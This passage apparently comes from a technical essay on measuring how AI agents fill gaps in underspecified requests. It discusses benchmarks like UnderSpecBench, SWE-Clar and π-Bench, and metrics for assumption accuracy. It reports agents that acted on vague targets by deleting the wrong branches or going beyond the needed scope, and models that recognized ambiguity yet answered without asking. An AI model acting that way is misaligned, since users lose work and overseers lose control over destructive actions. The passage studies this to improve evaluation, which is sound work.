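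That bar is also stricter than many users need. With the 90% threshold from the staging example, models could safely fill at least 41.1% of the gaps, and probably more.

The rate varied with the type of requirement. Models met the threshold in 70.7% of cases for format requirements, but in only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about bad weather. The rate was 65.2% for requirements taken from published instructions and 21.5% for those the researchers found by examining models' mistakes. Requirements chosen from mistakes would naturally be harder, and they made up 41.7% of the list. The overall rate of 41.1% depends on this mix, so it isn't a general rate at which models guess what people want.

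The comparison between models gives some support to the benign explanation. The reasoning model o3-mini met the threshold in 44.7% of cases, about a fifth more often than Llama-3.3-70B. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may use its extra reasoning to infer requirements. The improvement is modest, the models are now old, and none of them could have asked a question and received an answer. The study therefore shows that models can fill some gaps from convention and that a stronger model fills more, but it doesn't show that they ask less as a result.

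### How easily the guesses change

The models' guesses also depended on details that should have made no difference. How often a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much between sets of instructions when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. Conflicting requirements, such as covering every error and keeping the explanation simple, caused some of this variation. After the researchers excluded those, the typical spread was 0.8 points for stated requirements and more than 7 points for unstated ones.

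Updates to a model had a similar effect. Most improved its results or hardly changed them, but accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When the instructions didn't ask for responses that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce them than the May version.

A newer agent may infer intent better overall than an older one and still have lost a default that a particular user relied on. A tester who checked the older agent's assumptions therefore can't apply those results to the newer one. To compare the two, the tester has to score both on the same gaps, with several wordings of each request.

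Agents can also make errors when a request states every requirement. GPT-4o met requirements about 99% of the time when it received them one at a time, but 85.0% of the time when it received 19 together. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identified 14 tasks on which removing details from the prompt turned failing code into working code for at least two models and broke working code for none. Because agents don't always perform best on a complete request, testers should measure how well each agent handles the full version before they attribute an error to a missing detail.

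### Right on average, wrong for this user

A widespread convention can still mislead the agent about a particular person. If a developer writes "delete the backups from before 03/04", an agent that assumes American dates will read the date as March 4. Most of its users may mean that, but a British developer would mean April 3.

Suppose that an assumption is right for 99% of requests from a group that sends 80% of them, and for 54% of requests from everyone else. Its overall accuracy is

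$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.54 = 0.90$$

which is exactly the threshold in the staging example. Yet an agent that could tell the two groups apart should act for the first and ask the second. An average hides the fact that one group of users gets nearly all the errors.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, looked for such differences in chatbots' default answers. They gave GPT-4o questions without any information about who was asking. A second model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, then rated each answer's relevance to different users from 1 to 5. It rated the answers as more relevant to people with a basic understanding of the subject than to experts. It also gave higher ratings for Western cultural contexts, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults.

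The evidence for some of these differences is weak, because a model did the rating. When people rated a sample of 25 questions for each of three characteristics, their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. The income result could therefore reflect the model's way of rating as much as the answers. The study also measures how well an answer fits, which is a looser standard than whether an agent deleted the right file. Still, it gives testers a good reason to vary the user as well as the request. A test built around one fictional person, like Ning and colleagues' test, can't show whether an agent's assumptions work equally well for other people.

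The same research shows why testers need to specify the user's intent before grading answers. When five model judges had no details about the user, they preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash's answer in 53% of cases and GPT-4o's in 39%. When both the chatbots and the judges received those details, GPT-4o won 68% to 32%. Human judges shifted in the same direction, but by less. A judge who doesn't know what the user wanted may reward a confident guess because it reads well.

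### Making a gap by removing a detail

The simplest way to know what the user wanted is to start with a complete request and remove part of it. The removed part is then the correct answer. Pu and colleagues automated this in LHAW, which turns existing tests for agents into tests with incomplete requests.

They began with tasks that agents could complete, or at least make good progress on, when given full instructions, so that a later failure was more likely to come from the missing detail. A language model then divided each request into removable details of four types: the goal, the constraints, the inputs (such as which file to use) and the context (such as jargon or company rules). It scored each detail 0, 0.5 or 1 on two measures. "Criticality" is how badly the task would fail if the agent used the wrong value. "Guessability" is whether the agent could recover the right value, and its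 three levels roughly match the three kinds of gap. A score of 0 means that someone must tell the agent, 0.5 that the agent could find the answer by looking, and 1 that there is an obvious default or the answer appears elsewhere.

The method ranks details by

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

If using the wrong value would make the task fail, a detail scores 1 if only the user knows it, 0.5 if the agent could look it up, and 0 if it has an obvious default. A test built from the highest-scoring details would therefore resemble HiL-Bench and leave the agent little to infer. Testers who want to measure inference have to include lower-scoring details on purpose.

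Next, the method removes the chosen details or replaces them with vaguer wording, and agents attempt the incomplete tasks several times. The results sort the tasks into four classes:

- "Outcome-critical" tasks, which the agent never completes.
- "Divergent" tasks, which it completes in some attempts, or with varying results.
- "Benign" tasks, which it completes every time.
- "New tasks", where it always reaches the same result, which satisfies the shortened request but not the original. For example, removing an age range from "find me all users between the age of 18–34" leaves a perfectly clear request for all users.

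Pu and colleagues discarded the new tasks and kept 285 of the others. They chose the proportion of each class, so the overall failure rate doesn't measure how often real requests cause trouble.

The results are more informative when separated by the type of missing detail. In tasks that use various online tools, agents that couldn't ask the user still succeeded on 75% to 92% of the tasks that lacked context. Being able to ask made little difference for most of them. When a constraint was missing, such as a limit or a date range, they succeeded on only 31% to 37%, and being able to ask added 29 to 45 percentage points. This fits the idea that models can often supply background knowledge but can't know a user's particular limits. In programming, *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) similarly found that agents recover the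 intent and scope of a request more reliably than details such as how the data should behave.

These success rates are generous, because a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. An agent choosing at random among three branches would pass about 70% of the time, since $1-(2/3)^3 \approx 0.70$.

### What the classes can't show

Labeling a gap harmless because an agent filled it correctly in every attempt is also risky when there are few attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of filling a gap correctly will succeed three times out of three with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%. About half of such gaps would be labeled harmless, although in the staging example the agent should ask about all of them.

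Consistency among a model's attempts is also a poor sign that the context settled what the user meant. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had coding models write ten solutions to each of a set of incomplete programming tasks. For 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test, all ten solutions behaved the same way. A model can settle on one reading without evidence for it, and that reading can be wrong.

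The labels also depend on which agent made the attempts. On programming tasks labeled outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 never succeeded without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 45% of them without asking. If testers sort gaps by what an older agent can do, they will label as "must ask" some gaps that a newer one can fill from the files. They would then mistake the newer agent's silence for suppression when it came from better inference.

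Sorting the gaps by what the available material contains is safer. A person can check whether a file or message supports one answer, as the reviewers did for Ning and colleagues. The tester can then remove that evidence, keep the request and the correct answer the same, and see whether the agent starts asking again. LHAW changes only the request, so it doesn't control whether the files still contain the answer.

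Removing a detail doesn't always mean the agent needs to ask about it. In one of LHAW's examples, the original request is to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened version leaves out the calculation but still asks for a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The expected question is what calculation to perform, but the column names already make that clear. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed the subject from factual questions, and models answered 31.8% of them correctly, compared with 59.9% of the complete versions. Testers therefore need to measure how often an agent can succeed by guessing, as Trinh and colleagues did.

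Some of the details missing from the test tasks should also make no difference to the result. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) includes hidden details that would tell the agent something about the situation but don't affect what it should decide, so asking about them interrupts the user unnecessarily.

### Omissions that people really make

Requests with parts cut out often don't resemble what people write. In one spreadsheet task, the original request was for every value to be "horizontally centered" in its cell. After the deletion, the request was to make sure that all values "are in their cells". A person might leave out the alignment, but would be unlikely to write that sentence. An agent might ask about it because the wording is strange, or ignore it because it appears to require nothing, and neither response shows how the agent would handle an ordinary omission.

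The same task asked for a sky-blue header (#87CEEB). In one version the agent reads only that the header should have "an appropriate color". A user who wrote that would probably accept many colors, but the original request allows just one. Grading against the original request would count harmless assumptions as errors and make an agent seem to guess too much. Testers can avoid this by accepting every answer that would have satisfied the user, or by leaving out details that few users would care about.

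Pu and colleagues also told the agents that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Under these instructions, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts at the online-tool tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked in the programming tasks. Such rates can show differences between models under the same conditions, but not how often either model would ask a user who hadn't given such a warning.

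Requests that people wrote themselves avoid the odd wording. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 participants write specifications for Python programs, then had a model write the programs. Adding a light structure to the specifications reduced failures in hidden tests by only 8.7%. When participants also had to spell out constraints, unusual cases and error handling, failures fell by 47.2% and unsupported assumptions by 59.5%. This suggests that the model often filled in incorrectly the details that people naturally left out. The research queries that Wen and colleagues collected were also written naturally.

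Such requests, however, have no removed text to show what the author wanted. Hidden tests can supply the answer for a programming exercise, where the tester decides how the program should behave. For a request like the one about the staging branch, the tester has to ask the developer. It is best to ask before the agent acts, because a developer who has already seen a plausible result may decide it was what they meant all along.

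## Scoring whether unasked assumptions turn out right

Once the tester knows what the user wanted, they can mark each assumption the agent made without asking as right or wrong. Assumption accuracy is the share of these assumptions that are right, and measuring it takes four steps.

1. Fix the intended answer. Before any agent runs, the tester writes down the value the user wants for each gap, and any other values the user would accept.
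2. Let the agent act. It gets the incomplete request, its usual tools and a way to ask questions.
3. Record which reading it acted on. The tester compares the files, branches and services before and after the run. If the agent asked about a gap, that gap doesn't count as an assumption.
4. Score the reading against the intended answer, separately from whether the agent completed the task.

In the staging example, we can tell how the agent interpreted the request by checking which branch is gone. The agent's final message is weaker evidence because it may not mention the assumption. Wen and colleagues had a language model sort research agents' responses by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. Those labels don't show whether the agent's assumption was right.

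Let $U$ be the set of gaps the agent filled without asking, $v_j$ the value it used for gap $j$, and $V_j$ the set of values the user would accept. Assumption accuracy is then

$$A = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{j \in U} \mathbb{1}[v_j \in V_j]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the value is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. An agent that stops without asking or acting hasn't filled the gap, so the tester should report those gaps separately. It also matters that the sum runs over gaps and not over tasks. An agent that fills each gap correctly 90% of the time would get all five gaps in a task right only 59% of the time, if its errors are independent.

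### Why completion is the wrong score

An agent can complete a task while acting on a wrong assumption, for example by deleting the wrong branch. When *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) left a constraint unstated, every run that completed the task violated that constraint.

An agent can also get a good completion score while inferring very little. *π-Bench* (2026) tests personal assistants on 100 tasks with 524 unstated requirements. A simulated user tracks each requirement and notes whether the agent met it without being told, asked about it, or did neither. In the last case the user supplies the requirement, so the agent can still deliver a good result. Kimi K2.5 met 61.6% of the completion criteria, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro with 60.0%. But before being told, it met or asked about only 43.1% of the unstated requirements, compared with 57.1% for Gemini.

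The researchers also removed earlier sessions that contained relevant information. Across three models, the share of requirements that the agent met or asked about fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points, while completion fell by only 2.5 points. A tester who looked only at completion would have missed most of the effect.

### Wrong targets and excess scope

An agent that changes things can pick the wrong object, or do too much. Ji and colleagues built their test of coding agents, UnderSpecBench, to detect both. For each run $r$ they record three facts, each 1 if true and 0 if not:

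- $I_r$: the agent performed the intended action on the intended target.
- $W_r$: the agent acted on some other object.
- $O_r$: the agent went beyond what the task needed, for instance with a broader or more destructive command.

Applied to the staging request, the three facts come out as follows.

| What the agent did | Intended action | Wrong target | Over-scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted `staging-v1` | Yes | No | No |
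| Deleted `staging-old`, another of the developer's own branches | No | Yes | No |
| Deleted `staging-v1` and its backups | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deleted all three branches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asked, or stopped | No | No | No |

Over $N$ runs, the rates are

$$\text{safe success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_r I_r(1-W_r)(1-O_r), \qquad \text{wrong target} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_r W_r, \qquad \text{over-scope} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_r O_r$$

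One check isn't enough, because a test that only checks whether the intended branch is gone would count the run as a success even if the agent deleted all three branches.

The rates also depend on whether $N$ includes every run or only those in which the agent acted. Every run with an action is either a safe success or contains at least one violation. In UnderSpecBench, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness. The abstract presents this range as a share of all runs, but the range for all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%.

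### What UnderSpecBench found

Besides deleting branches, the 69 task families include jobs such as rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Each draws on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behavior, such as GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017. Every family has 32 versions of the instruction, which vary along three axes:

- Intent clarity, with four levels, is how plainly the instruction states the action.
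- Target certainty, also with four levels, runs from a full, unique name to a phrase that fits several objects.
- Blast radius, with two levels, is how far a mistake would spread. The wording places the operation either on a contained system or on a shared or production one.

That makes $69 \times 4 \times 4 \times 2 = 2{,}208$ prompts. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same within a family, so any difference in behavior between versions must come from the wording.

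Each agent worked in an isolated container, with real tools such as Git where possible and imitations of heavier services. A program checked whether the agent's actions were right by comparing the state of the system before and after the run, without using a language model. When the agent hadn't acted, a language model classified its last message, and a human annotator agreed with the classification in 85 of 100 sampled cases.

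The table pools results from all five configurations tested: Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode; Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code; and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex. The last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted.

| Wording of the instruction | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target named in full | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
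| Vaguest target | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent stated in full | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Vaguest intent | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained damage | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Widespread damage | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Vague targets caused by far the most harm. Agents still acted in 59.5% of the runs with a vague target, and when they acted, they chose a wrong target about three quarters of the time. Their assumption accuracy for the target was therefore at most 24.9%. By the rule for when to ask, acting at that accuracy makes sense only if a question is more than three quarters as bad for the user as a wrong action, which is hard to believe when the action is deleting a branch or rolling back a release.

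But these results are weak evidence about how well the agents can infer intent. The vaguest wordings fit several objects by design, and the researchers didn't separate the gaps that could be resolved from the files from those that couldn't. The runs mostly show what agents do when a request leaves the target open. In the logs, the agents picked a plausible object from their surroundings and went ahead.

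How much damage a mistake could do barely affected whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread, and outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. An agent that weighed the stakes should have held back more when a mistake would spread. We would expect this insensitivity if asking had been suppressed, but the researchers tested no older versions of these agents, so it may not be new. They also tested only two levels of damage, compared with four levels of vagueness, so the contrast in damage was weaker.

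The over-scope rate is harder to interpret, because it was already 31.4% when the instruction named the target. Some of those runs had vague wording about the action. Agents also went beyond the necessary scope far more often on infrastructure settings (77.2% of runs), where one change can affect everything that shares the setting, than on issue tracking and similar work (14.4%). A missing detail doesn't explain all of that, so the wrong-target rate is the better measure of whether an agent guessed the user's meaning.

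The researchers also switched off confirmation prompts, so the models acted on their guesses without anyone's approval. In ordinary use, a person would catch some of the errors, though perhaps not many if people approve nearly every prompt. The three models were not the strongest of 2026.

AM-Bench is a partial check on newer models. Huang and colleagues ran five models from mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses on 48 tasks. Success rates averaged 76.5% with full instructions but ranged from only 13.6% to 24.8% across models with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna came first and second with full instructions but fourth and fifth with incomplete ones. These rates don't directly measure how often assumptions were right, because agents that asked a question got no reply and often failed the task even when the question was sensible.

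### Equally accurate, on different requests

UnderSpecBench can also mislead anyone comparing how well two agents infer intent. For each configuration, the table below gives the share of all runs in which it asked a question, the share in which it acted, and how often it was right when it acted. The last column is explained below.

| Configuration | Asked | Acted | Right when it acted | Possible accuracy if it had always acted |
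|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 1.7% | 83.1% | 44.3% | 36.8–53.7% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 10.5% | 57.5% | 44.0% | 25.3–67.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 31.8% | 48.1% | 32.2% | 15.5–67.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 38.3% | 47.7% | 41.5% | 19.8–72.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 44.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% | 21.4–73.0% |

DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked questions, and it was right in about 44% of the runs in which it acted ($36.8/83.1$). Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 44.5% of runs and was also right about 44% of the time when it acted ($21.4/48.4$). These similar rates are not enough to conclude that the two are equally good at working out what users mean or that Haiku's questions were unnecessary.

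That doesn't follow, because the two models acted on different runs. Haiku in Claude Code acted in 65.3% of runs with a fully named target and 36.4% of runs with the vaguest target, while DeepSeek-v4 acted in 82.9% and 81.3%. About a third of Haiku's actions therefore came from requests with a fully named target, compared with a quarter of DeepSeek-v4's. DeepSeek-v4 did as well as Haiku on a harder mix of requests. This is only weak evidence that it guessed better, because nobody knows how Haiku would have done on the requests it asked about.

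Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains it with loans in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if a loan officer approved the loan, so the records can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Similarly, if the agent asked a question during a run, the run doesn't show what it would have guessed.

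One way to handle missing outcomes is to assume first that they would all have been bad and then that they would all have been good. The last column of the table shows the resulting ranges. DeepSeek-v4 was right in 36.8% of all runs and didn't act in 16.9%, so if it had always acted, it would have been right in 36.8% to 53.7% of runs. The range for Haiku in Claude Code is 21.4% to 73.0%, which contains all of DeepSeek-v4's range, so on this evidence either could be much better than the other.

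The same method does settle whether the vague targets caused the fall in safe success. With a named target, agents were right in at least 48.1% of all runs ($0.709 \times 0.679$). With the vaguest target, they were right in 5.1% and didn't act in 40.5%. Even if they would have been right every time they didn't act, the total would be 45.6%, which is still lower.

### Making both agents guess

The problem matters most when comparing an older agent with a newer one. The older agent asks more, so the tasks it does without asking are mostly the ones it finds easy. It can therefore look more accurate than the newer agent even if the newer one is better at every task. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with factual questions. One model answers 5% of them and gets 99% of those right, while another answers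 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

The remedy is to make both agents guess on the same items. D'Amour points out that AI systems, unlike loan officers, can be rerun on past cases. A tester who has specified the intended answer can also score any guess, whereas a lender can never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

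The tester first lets both agents ask questions and notes which gaps each one asks about. Both agents then attempt the same requests without being able to ask, and are told to use their best judgment. The most useful comparison is on the gaps that only the older agent asked about. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, these are the 30 in the middle group. If the newer agent infers intent better, its assumptions would be right on 95% of them, against 80% for the older agent. If it instead has a lower threshold for going ahead without asking, both agents would be right on 80%.

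Zhang and colleagues also provide a formula that splits an error rate into two parts: how well a model answers, and how well it picks the questions to leave unanswered. If we treat asking as leaving a task unanswered, the error rate of an agent that acts on a share $c$ of tasks is

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the share of all tasks that the older agent gets wrong when it has to guess on every one. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of those errors that the newer agent corrects by guessing better, divided by the number of tasks it acts on. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of the tasks the newer agent asks about that the older agent would have got wrong.

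In the 100-task example, the older agent gets 23 tasks wrong when it has to guess, so $r_0 = 0.23$. Both of the possible newer versions act on 70 tasks and ask about the same 30, of which the older agent would get 15 wrong, so $G_{\text{dis}} = 0.5$. The version with better inference corrects 4.5 errors on average:

$$r = \frac{0.23}{0.7} - \frac{4.5}{70} - \frac{0.3}{0.7}\times 0.5 \approx 0.329 - 0.064 - 0.214 \approx 0.050$$

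The version with a lower threshold corrects none, so its error rate is $0.329 - 0.214 \approx 0.114$. The two versions choose their questions equally well, and the whole difference between them comes from better guesses.

Zhang and colleagues used the formula to compare models trained to decline factual questions with ordinary models that withheld answers below a confidence threshold. At the same answer rate, the trained models made fewer errors, so they seemed to have learned when to decline. But with a good measure of confidence, the ordinary models chose which answers to withhold just as well. For both kinds of model, about 84% to 85% of the withheld answers would have been wrong. The trained models' remaining advantage was that the answers they gave were more accurate. The study tested factual questions rather than user intentions, so its numbers don't carry over to agents, but the same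 confusion between answering better and knowing when to decline could easily arise there.

An agent told to guess instead of asking may search harder than it usually would, or stop. Both agents therefore need the same instruction, and the tester has to count the runs in which each one stops. The test also needs to be large. With 30 tasks per agent, the difference between 95% and 80% would have a margin of error of about 16 points, more than the 15-point difference itself. With 120 tasks per agent, the margin would be about 8 points.

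This problem is smaller when agents ask questions at similar rates. In π-Bench, each of the nine models asked about between 8% and 12% of the unstated requirements. The share of the remaining requirements that a model met unprompted is a rough measure of its assumption accuracy, and it ranged from 48% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 71% for Qwen3.6 Plus. So models that ask nearly the same number of questions can differ a great deal in how well they infer what the user wants.

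These figures could be too low or too high. They count a requirement the agent hadn't yet addressed as a wrong guess, which lowers them. The simulated user also had instructions to trust the agent's account of its work without checking facts, which could raise them. Human experts disagreed with only 1.5% of the classifications in a sample of 120 runs. This shows that the simulated user applied the rules consistently, but not that the rules are right.

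### Asking the agent what it understood

When the software is complicated, it can be hard to tell from the result how the agent interpreted the request. Evaluators could ask the agent, but a question such as "which cancellations qualify for a refund?" would alert it to a gap in the request that it had missed.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by splitting each run in two. Its 100 tasks come from real software jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on the freelance marketplace Upwork. An agent first questions a simulated client for as long as it likes. The researchers then freeze everything it has learned and start two separate runs from that point. In one, the agent writes software that has to pass acceptance tests. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants (512 across all tasks), and nothing from this run reaches the coding run. A correct answer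 scores 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

Of the nine frontier models tested, GPT-6 Astra did best, passing all the tests on 67% of tasks and scoring 87.5% on the questions. GLM-5.3 Flash passed the fewest tasks, 39%, and scored 73.2% on the questions. Models that understood the requirements better also tended to build better software, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two scores.

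Those question scores mix what the client told the agent with what the agent worked out for itself, so they don't measure assumption accuracy. Setting aside unusually short and long conversations, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, by the time the agent stopped asking. Agents also sometimes misunderstood what they had heard, giving wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed. A tester should exclude these errors from assumption accuracy, since the agent did ask.

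A version of the test with no client comes closer to forcing models to guess. Using only the request and the project's files, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41.4% on the questions and GLM-5.3 Flash scored 35.1%. With the complete requirements they scored 93.1% and 96.2%, so they could explain the requirements when they had them. These two models couldn't infer most of what the client wanted. They had the lowest question scores of the nine models in the main test, though, and a stronger model might infer more. Li and colleagues didn't run the other seven without a client, so the results don't show how well frontier models infer what a client wants.

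### When the answers and the code disagree

Comparing the two runs requirement by requirement shows that an agent's account of a task can differ from what it builds. Agents' code passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time when they answered correctly, and still passed 34% to 68% of the time when they answered wrongly.

For each model, 6.1% to 7.8% of the requirements had a correct answer but failing code. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error if the historical data was malformed. But its code first converted the data into a list, which turned an invalid input into a valid empty one, so no error appeared. A tester who judged the model's assumptions by its code alone would have mistaken this programming error for a misunderstanding of the client.

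The reverse happened in another task, where the same model didn't mention in its answer what a filter should do if nothing matched, but its code correctly returned an empty result. The model may have worked this out while programming, or the usual way of writing such a filter may have returned an empty result by default.

When scoring for safety, the score must depend on what the agent did, since understanding the user's intent doesn't help a user whose branch is gone. Records of both the agent's actions and its answers help distinguish better inference from suppressed asking. If a newer agent's answers are mostly correct in the cases where its results are wrong, its inference isn't the problem.

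### When the recorded answer is disputed

These scores all depend on the recorded answers being right. If the recorded answer is wrong for 5% of gaps, an agent that fills 95% of gaps as the user intended will appear to be right only about 90% of the time. In the staging example, acting is sensible at 95% but borderline at 90%. Such errors lower good agents' scores the most, because a poor agent would often have been wrong anyway.

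UnderSpecBench allows exactly one safe action per task. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may not credit some defensible actions, and that people could disagree about the minimum scope of a few tasks. These limitations affect the over-scope rate more than the wrong-target rate, because it's usually easier to tell which branch the developer meant than whether a command was broader than necessary.

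The answers in SWE-Clar needed more interpretation. GPT-6 Astra extracted each client's requirements, including implied ones, from conversations between real clients and freelancers. Two people with industry experience checked that the requirements, questions and tests were consistent. The researchers also ran the tests on correct alternative programs, to make sure the tests didn't reject valid solutions, and on programs with a deliberate error. When the sources for an answer conflicted, they reviewed it again or decided by hand. These are good precautions, but GPT-6 Astra also helped write the tests and then ranked first on the benchmark. Its tendencies could have influenced what counted as the right answer where the client's wishes were unclear.

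A simulated client makes mistakes even when it has the complete requirements. A separate supervisor agent reviewed the client's replies to 4,418 questions and sent back 561. In 46% of those cases, the client's first reply was wrong and the revised one was right. Without the review, around 6% of all replies would have misled the agent, and the resulting errors would have counted against the agent's score.

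If two careful people read the same files and disagree about what the user meant, the answer isn't clear from the files, and the agent probably should have asked. A tester can have several people fill each gap independently before the test, then report the results with and without the gaps they disagreed on.

### Lucky guesses

An agent can also get a requirement right by luck. In SWE-Clar, for 2.3% to 5.7% of requirements, the agent gave a wrong answer but its code passed the tests. The starter projects failed the tests for all 512 requirements, so the agents must have written the code that made them pass. Some of these cases may be luck. In others, the agent may have realized its mistake after answering, or the model that graded the answers may have made an error.

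If the agent chooses among $k$ equally plausible candidates, the tester can subtract the expected luck. Suppose the agent knows the answer in a share $s$ of cases and picks at random in the rest. Its accuracy is then $A = s + (1-s)/k$, which gives

$$s = \frac{A - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

If an agent guesses at random among three branches whenever it doesn't know the answer, an accuracy of 50% means that it knew the answer only 25% of the time. This correction for guessing is less reliable when one branch is a natural default, because agents then don't guess at random.

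Running each task several times also helps show how consistently an agent succeeds. In AM-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 24.8% of its runs on incomplete tasks. If every run had that same chance of success, it would have succeeded at least once in three attempts on 57.5% of tasks and in all three on 1.5%. If it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, both figures would have been 24.8%. The actual figures were 39.9% and 11.0%, so a good part of its success came on tasks that it failed in other attempts. GLM-5.3 had a slightly lower average, 23.7%, but succeeded in all three attempts on more tasks, 12.3%. Not all of this variation comes from guessing, since agents also ran out of time, made technical errors or stopped to ask.

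An agent that always makes the same lucky choice, such as deleting the first branch on the list, passes every repetition of a task. The tester can catch it by changing which answer is right. The staging task would have three versions, identical except for the name of the retired branch in last week's message. An agent that reads the message deletes the right branch in all three, while one that always picks the first name is right in only one. If the tester then removes the message, no agent can average better than one in three without asking.

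## Checking whether the agent noticed what was missing

Changing which answer is right exposes an agent that always makes the same choice and was right by luck, but it doesn't show whether the agent knew there were other options. Suppose two agents delete `staging-old` when the developer meant `staging-v1`. One listed the branches, saw three candidates and picked one. The other searched for "staging", stopped at the first match and never learned of the others. The developer loses the same work, but the agents need different fixes. The first should require more confidence before acting without asking, or estimate its chances of being right more realistically. The second should look further before it acts.

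Correct assumptions hide the same difference, since either agent could have happened to delete the right branch.

Testers can ask the agent whether a request is ambiguous, read the reasoning it writes before it acts, or change the instruction and see whether its behavior changes.

### Asking directly

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compares how models judge a question with how they respond when they have to answer it. Su and Cardie sampled 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, an existing collection. Of these, 425 have one clear reading and 575 are ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 specific readings each. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

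Ten models answered each question and, in a separate task, judged whether it was ambiguous. They did each task with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for that question. Another model labeled each response by whether it contained an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal.

Most of the models recognized ambiguous questions fairly well, often identifying 60% to 80% of them. But when they had to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. A model that labels 60% of them ambiguous but asks for clarification on 5% must be answering at least 55% without asking, even though it would label them ambiguous. For those questions, failing to see the ambiguity can't fully explain why the model didn't ask.

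The recognition rates are flattering, though, because many models called clear questions ambiguous too. A model that called everything ambiguous would recognize 100% of the ambiguous questions without having noticed anything. If a model says "ambiguous" for a share $h$ of the ambiguous questions and a share $f$ of the clear ones, its real ability to tell them apart is better measured by

$$h - f$$

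GPT-4 had the opposite bias. It was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones, so $h - f$ was roughly 5 to 17 points. Testers therefore need to ask the direct question about complete requests as well as incomplete ones. They should also ask it in a separate copy of the run, as SWE-Clar does.

It also helps to ask the agent what is missing, because it can call a request ambiguous for the wrong reason. When Su and Cardie's models correctly called a question ambiguous, they gave shared names and multiple versions as the reason more often than people did, and missing scope, such as which part of a war the user meant, much less often. An agent that calls the staging request ambiguous because it doesn't know which repository to use hasn't noticed what is actually missing.

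An agent that asks one good question before starting work may still be making an unstated assumption about something else. Huang and colleagues tested how models gather missing information, and asked them how many facts they would need before they could answer. On logic problems that lacked two facts, the models guessed too low about four times as often as they guessed too high. They also tended to stop asking too early, and telling them the true number helped only a little.

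Su and Cardie's results are weaker evidence about how often models should ask. The prompt told the models to answer, and a wrong answer about an actress does little harm. A response that listed the actress for each version would have counted as answering rather than asking, even though it would have served the user well. The ten models, which include GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5, are also old by the standards of late 2026. The study is good evidence that models can recognize ambiguity without asking about it, but it can't show how often current agents do this.

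### When more context means fewer questions

With the retrieved passages, the models' average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on the clear questions and from 46% to 55% on the ambiguous ones. The models also asked clarifying questions even less often.

The benign explanation is that the models asked fewer questions because they had become better at inferring what users wanted. The evidence partly fits this, since the drop was larger when the user's question was clear and asking for clarification would only have wasted the user's time.

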